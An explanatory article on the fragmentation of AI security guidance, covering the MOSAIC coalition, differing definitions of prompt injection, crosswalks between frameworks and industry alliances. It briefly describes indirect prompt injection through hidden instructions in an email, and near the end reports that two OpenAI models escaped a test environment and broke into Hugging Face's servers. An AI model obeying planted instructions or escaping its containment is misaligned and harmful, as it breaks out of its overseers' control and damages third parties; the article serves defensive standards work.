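A bank that uses MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI may also have to work with NIST's catalogue, OWASP's lists and the ETSI standard. These overlap in much of what they cover, but they organize it differently and sometimes use the same word to mean different things. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, complained in its founding charter of "a patchwork of guidelines and standards which are often inconsistent and siloed" (CoSAI, 2024). In April 2026, eight groups that write such guidance, including CoSAI, agreed to coordinate their work under the name MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination).

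### One attack, three definitions

Suppose a stranger sends an email with hidden instructions for the AI assistant that will read it. Three texts classify this attack as follows:

| Text | Name of the attack | What the name covers |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's catalogue | Indirect prompt injection | Instructions that an attacker plants in something the model reads. Attacks by the user are a separate entry |
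| OWASP's 2026 list for language models | Prompt injection | Planted instructions, attacks by the user, and innocent input that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways |
| The draft European standard prEN 18282 | Indirect prompt injection, and possibly data poisoning as well | Instructions embedded in data that the system later processes |

Suppose a company finds 100 unusual events in its assistant's logs. In 10 of them an outsider planted instructions, in 30 a user tried to get around the rules, and in 60 a user's harmless wording confused the assistant. The company could truthfully report 10 cases of indirect prompt injection under NIST's definitions, 40 cases of direct and indirect prompt injection combined, or 100 cases of prompt injection under OWASP's definition. Anyone comparing its figure with another company's would first need to know which definition each had used.

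OWASP's own lists also use different terms for related risks. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an online guide for security teams, matches "prompt injection" in the list for language models with "agent goal hijack" in the list for agents and "tool poisoning" in a list for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. All three risks have the same root cause, untrusted input that changes what the system does. Some of this variety is reasonable, since people who build a chatbot and people who secure a tool connection need different advice. It causes trouble mainly when people use the terms in statistics, contracts or audits.

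It is less clear how much harm the confusion does. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), which announced MOSAIC, links conflicting definitions to "real incidents". As evidence, SANS, which trains security staff, cites its own survey, in which 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats and 27% reported breaches linked to such gaps. But those figures are about a shortage of skills, and they don't show that contradictory guidance caused any breaches. SANS's research chief, Rob T. Lee, says that students who ask which framework to follow get different answers. His remark is better evidence that the confusion exists, but it doesn't show how much harm results.

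People who notice the problem also tend to respond by writing new guidance. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) makes the fair point that MITRE's, NIST's and OWASP's documents each cover "only slices" of the subject, and presents Cisco's own framework in response.

### The agreement of 21 April

The OWASP AI Exchange and SANS held MOSAIC's invitation-only founding meeting in Arlington, Virginia. MOSAIC's *Collective coordination on AI security standardization* lists eight founding initiatives. Two belong to OWASP: the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project, which publishes the top ten lists. The others are NIST, SANS, CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security, and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small research group. The Cloud Security Alliance writes guidance for cloud computing, and the Center for Internet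 Security publishes a widely used set of general security controls.

The group decided to coordinate as MOSAIC, use GitHub as its common platform, keep every participant fully independent, and prefer light coordination to more committees. SANS added next steps: agreeing on definitions of "safety", "security" and "risk", exchanging plans in a standard format, and deciding how the group would admit members.

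The published decisions include no voting rule and don't require members to change their own texts. If seven of the eight founders preferred NIST's narrower meaning of prompt injection, OWASP could keep its wider one. An ISO/IEC committee, by contrast, produces one common text even when some members disagree. The looser arrangement allowed the founders to agree in an afternoon, and it was probably the only one all eight would have accepted, since a federal agency could hardly let outside groups decide the wording of its guidance.

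The founders have described MOSAIC in different ways. Rob van der Veer, who founded the AI Exchange and led the meeting, said the job was to connect existing frameworks, not build another. But the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) promised that MOSAIC would publish "clear, practical best practices" and that working groups would begin immediately. It isn't clear how working groups fit with a decision to avoid committees.

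OWASP also faced some competition to host the effort. In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, Van der Veer (2026) asked OWASP's board to speed up approval of the GitHub repository, because more than two weeks had passed and he didn't want another founder to start a rival one. He called this OWASP's "window of opportunity". In the worst case, he wrote, MOSAIC would be a map of a few initiatives in a standard format, with a list of some issues to align on, such as terminology. He thought even that would be worth having, and he was probably right.

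### What MOSAIC has delivered

So far MOSAIC has delivered very little. In June 2026, OWASP's *MOSAIC*, the repository's front page, had a statement of purpose, a roadmap and a contribution guide, but no releases. Their absence is weak evidence by itself, because a group that writes documents doesn't need GitHub's release feature. MOSAIC's *Roadmap* is more informative. It listed the shared definitions, a template for describing each initiative and a first joint topic (AI agent identity, with NIST as convenor) as still in progress.

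The first milestone was a charter, due on 1 August 2026, meant to get the organisations themselves to agree to the arrangement, "in addition to the personal commitments already made". The founding agreement was therefore weaker than the press releases implied, because it depended at least partly on individuals. MOSAIC does not appear to have published the charter or any agreed definition.

MOSAIC's members kept publishing separately in the meantime. OWASP released a new list for language models in August, and NIST released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents in November. CoSAI (2026) published a second version of its MCP security guidance on 25 September and introduced a maturity model for AI supply chains on 5 October. Each project has its own timetable, so a member with a document nearly ready has little reason to wait for a common definition.

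Agent identity was a sensible first topic for MOSAIC. NIST had issued a concept paper on it, and CoSAI had published its own guidance in April, according to the coalition's review of its second year (CoSAI, 2026). If later editions of the two documents use the same terms, MOSAIC will have achieved a verifiable result.

### How a crosswalk works

Another way to deal with conflicting documents is to leave them as they are and link their contents in a table called a crosswalk. For each item in one framework, the person making the table looks for matching items in another and records the links. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's method. The person making the table should first decide who will use it and in which direction it runs. The simplest kind of link records only that two items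 are related. More informative kinds record that one item supports another, that the two are equivalent or contradict each other, or how far they overlap.

Overlap is easiest to see with sets. Let *A* be the set of actions that need a person's approval under one document, and *B* the set that need approval under another. A company that meets the first document automatically meets the second only if everything in *B* is also in *A*, which mathematicians write as *B* ⊆ *A*. If the first document requires approval before an agent sends any email, the possibilities look like this:

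| The second document requires approval before the agent | Relationship | Does a company that meets the first also meet the second? |
|---|---|---|
| sends any email | Equal | Yes |
| sends an email outside the company | *B* is part of *A* | Yes |
| sends any message, including chat | *A* is part of *B* | Only for email |
| sends customer data by any route | Partial overlap | Only for customer data sent by email |
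| deletes a file | None | No |

A table that recorded only "related" would mark the first four rows the same way, although the company would fail two of them. Some mappings record the difference. For example, the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026) uses NIST's method to connect NIST's guidance on generative AI with the framework's own controls.

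#### Prompt injection in OpenCRE

OpenCRE (Open Common Requirement Enumeration), an open-source project that van der Veer also founded, connects standards through shared topics, each linked to the relevant passages in those standards. SANS reported that the AI Exchange brought MOSAIC a taxonomy built on OpenCRE, and that a test version of the taxonomy was already available.

A developer might start at the AI Exchange's page on indirect prompt injection, follow its references to the shared topic in OpenCRE, and then go to passages in other guidance. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* mentions a chatbot that does the searching.

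A hub saves work. Linking 25 frameworks directly to one another takes 300 comparisons (25 × 24 / 2), while linking each to a hub takes 25. When one framework changes, its editors have one set of links to repair instead of 24.

The saving comes with a loss of precision, because partial overlap doesn't carry over from one link to the next. Suppose the shared topic is "prompt injection", and one document covers only planted instructions while another covers only users who try to override the rules. A hub could properly link to both because each overlaps with the topic, but they have no attack in common. A developer who went from one to the other would find advice for a different problem. Links that mean "equal" can safely be chained, as can links that mean "part of" if they all run in the same direction, but the rest are only suggestions for further reading.

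#### Prompt injection in OWASP's crosswalk

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's newer crosswalk, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on 1 September 2026, starts from OWASP's own risks and maps them to other organisations' documents, without a neutral hub. It covers 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists and 25 frameworks, so somebody has to judge 1,275 possible pairs.

An earlier version from April, described by its creator Guilherme Junior, in *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, covered 41 vulnerabilities and showed how the tables work. It had a separate file for each combination of list and framework, and each file answered one question: "which controls from framework X address vulnerability Y?" A security manager worried about prompt injection could look it up in several files:

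- In the file for the Center for Internet Security's controls, the manager would find safeguards sorted into three tiers.
- The MITRE ATLAS file gave matching attack techniques and references to real incidents.
- The file for the EU AI Act listed legal duties by article and the fines a company might face.

These links mean different things. A safeguard may stop the attack, an ATLAS technique is another description of the attack, and an article of the Act imposes a duty that may apply to the system under attack. OWASP's summary calls all of them "controls". A manager who knows one framework well can still use the crosswalk as an index to find the relevant parts of another in minutes.

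The April version also offered to score a company's coverage in 60 seconds. The user ticked the frameworks the company had implemented, and the program showed which risks remained uncovered. Guilherme Junior marked the score as unvalidated unless the user uploaded test results. The top grade, "Tool-Validated", required evidence for only 20 of the 41 entries. The accepted evidence also included compliance reports, which the project's own software can generate.

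### When linked requirements differ in strength

Sets can describe the scope of a requirement but not how strict it is. A crosswalk would naturally link the testing requirements in ETSI's EN 304 223 and in prEN 18282, since both concern AI security. ETSI requires the developer to have tested the system, while prEN 18282, a draft European standard, requires the provider to test it against acceptance criteria. A company whose agent failed nine out of ten attack tests could satisfy ETSI's requirement with an accurate test report and still fail the other. If its compliance software treated the two requirements as equivalent, the same report would count for both.

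Links between guidance documents can also obscure whether a measure is required or only recommended. Under EN 304 223, a developer *shall* limit an AI system's permissions, whereas OWASP and MITRE only recommend it. A reader who follows the link from the standard to OWASP gets more practical advice on the same defence. But a company that follows it from OWASP to the standard could assume that it has met the requirement because it has considered the advice.

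These links also don't show whether a defence works. NIST's outline for predictive AI connects vulnerability scanning to model poisoning, which a scan would probably miss. Copying that link into another crosswalk would make it look better established without adding evidence.

Links also go out of date. The research organisation RAND matched its control on blocking abnormal traffic to "LLM04", which was OWASP's number for model denial of service in 2023. In the 2026 list, the fourth entry is the supply chain. Readers of RAND's table can see the mismatch because it also gives the names, but software that matches entries by number can't. Anyone maintaining a crosswalk therefore needs to check every link when either document changes.

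### What comparisons have found

Few independent comparisons exist, and they mostly concern AI risk in general. West, Hubbard and Friedman, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, compared NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's AI Verify, among others. They found that these documents approach risks and mitigations in similar ways but differ in detail, and concluded that the documents complement one another. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, supports formal certification, and AI Verify covers testing. They also noted a gap in the literature on comparing technical controls, which engineers would need most.

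*Coalition Chaos* (2026), a broader survey by Zenity, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, examined 18 initiatives on AI security, many of them only months old. Seven worked on agent security, seven on standards for securing models and systems, and only two or three on certification and compliance. Groups are therefore duplicating advice in the area where buyers most want it, and very few are working on ways to check that it is followed.

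More than three months after MOSAIC's launch, Zenity concluded that the groups working on agents had no shared working group and that nobody was responsible for comparing their results. Yet four of the six Western groups Zenity named (NIST, OWASP, CoSAI and the Cloud Security Alliance) had representatives at MOSAIC's founding meeting. Zenity proposed a light coordinating body that wouldn't write its own standards, which is very close to what MOSAIC was meant to be. Zenity either overlooked MOSAIC or considered it too insubstantial to count, and neither is encouraging for MOSAIC.

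### The same companies in several groups

Agreement between documents is weaker evidence when the same people helped write them, and the same companies take part in many of these groups. Zenity counted Google and Microsoft in 10 each of the 18 initiatives it covered, and Anthropic in 8.

Statisticians have a simple way to show why this matters. Suppose *n* groups each estimate how well a defence works, and the errors in any two estimates have a correlation of *r*. The average of the estimates is then only as reliable as the average of

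*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With eight groups and no correlation, that is 8. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6. Nobody has measured the correlation between these groups, so 0.3 is only an illustration, but even modest overlap removes much of the value of counting heads.

The overlap extends to MOSAIC's founders. OWASP supplied two of the eight, and both OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance now have seats on CoSAI's technical steering committee. Zenity reported when it joined CoSAI that the group has more than 45 sponsors, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and Meta. According to CoSAI's *Join Us*, anyone can take part in the technical work for free, but the governing board is for paying organisations, whose fees range from $2,600 a year for the smallest companies to $70,000 for premier sponsors. Each paying organisation has one vote, whatever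 its fee. That limits the influence of the largest sponsors, though companies that buy and use AI are under-represented if they see no reason to join.

Zenity urges caution about its count because the organisers of four of the newest initiatives had published no list of participants, and some older groups have dozens of members besides the familiar names. It says that "a few companies lead often". Zenity is part of this pattern, as it has a seat on CoSAI's board and says its technology chief co-leads OWASP's scoring system for AI flaws.

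Membership also doesn't show who wrote the text. If Google and Microsoft had dictated the guidance in ten groups, the definitions would probably match, and they don't. The suspicion of false consensus is more convincing for the recommended defences than for the terms, because several documents recommend the same filters without testing them. The advice to limit an agent's permissions depends less on who endorses it, because readers can check the reasoning.

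Zenity suggests that groups with the same corporate backers are more likely to converge, and a company with staff in ten groups could start by asking those groups to use the same definitions.

### Links to the formal standards bodies

ISO, IEC, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are not among MOSAIC's founders. Members of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that adopts telecommunications standards, attended the forum as guests. MOSAIC's *News & announcements* mentions plans to align with ISO/IEC's subcommittee 42, which covers AI in general, but ISO/IEC 27090 came from subcommittee 27.

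MOSAIC's existing links to formal standards bodies run through its members. NIST contributes to the ISO/IEC committees. CoSAI is a project of OASIS, a consortium that adopts its own technical standards, and CoSAI's board can submit finished work to ISO, IEC or the International Telecommunication Union. The AI Exchange says it contributed 70 pages to each of ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282, though that figure doesn't show how much the committees kept. SANS describes van der Veer as co-editor of the European standard, so MOSAIC's most direct link to European standards work again depends on one person.

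This arrangement can work for sharing definitions, but it gives MOSAIC no way to settle a conflict with a formal standard. If its members defined "risk" differently from the EU AI Act, companies in Europe would still have to follow the Act. The founding organisations are also all American, a weakness in a group that wants to speak for the field. Zenity found no channel between China's AI security standards programme and the other governments' efforts.

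MOSAIC has announced no work on a common test, and neither NPL nor MITRE is a founder. Shared definitions alone would not make different laboratories' results comparable.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched another large group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, on 27 July 2026, three months after MOSAIC and days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face's servers. The alliance grew from roughly two dozen founding members to more than 120 members by 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Members include Microsoft, Cisco, Visa and BlackRock, but not Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, announced on 14 September that the alliance had joined it.

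The alliance mainly shares software. Microsoft contributed a tool for red-teaming models, and the identity company Okta contributed ways for agents to identify themselves, built on its own protocol. MOSAIC also chose agent identity for its first joint work. Widely used code can become the standard before any committee agrees on one, so the two groups have good reason to talk to each other.

There is no public sign that they do so formally. The alliance doesn't appear to have joined MOSAIC, though companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia belong to both the alliance and CoSAI and could carry information between them. The alliance's proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) could provide a more definite channel. Members would report incidents and near misses confidentially, and the alliance would look for defences that keep failing and turn the findings into recommendations. Campus Technology's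 *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists government and standards organisations among SAFE's proposed members.

SAFE could supply evidence from real systems about which defences fail, which the guidance badly lacks. OWASP's volunteers had to rely on public databases that probably miss most attacks on companies' own assistants. But SAFE was still a request for comments in August, and companies will report failures only if they trust that their reports will stay anonymous. The reports would also have to use common definitions, or the alliance would be counting different things as prompt injection.
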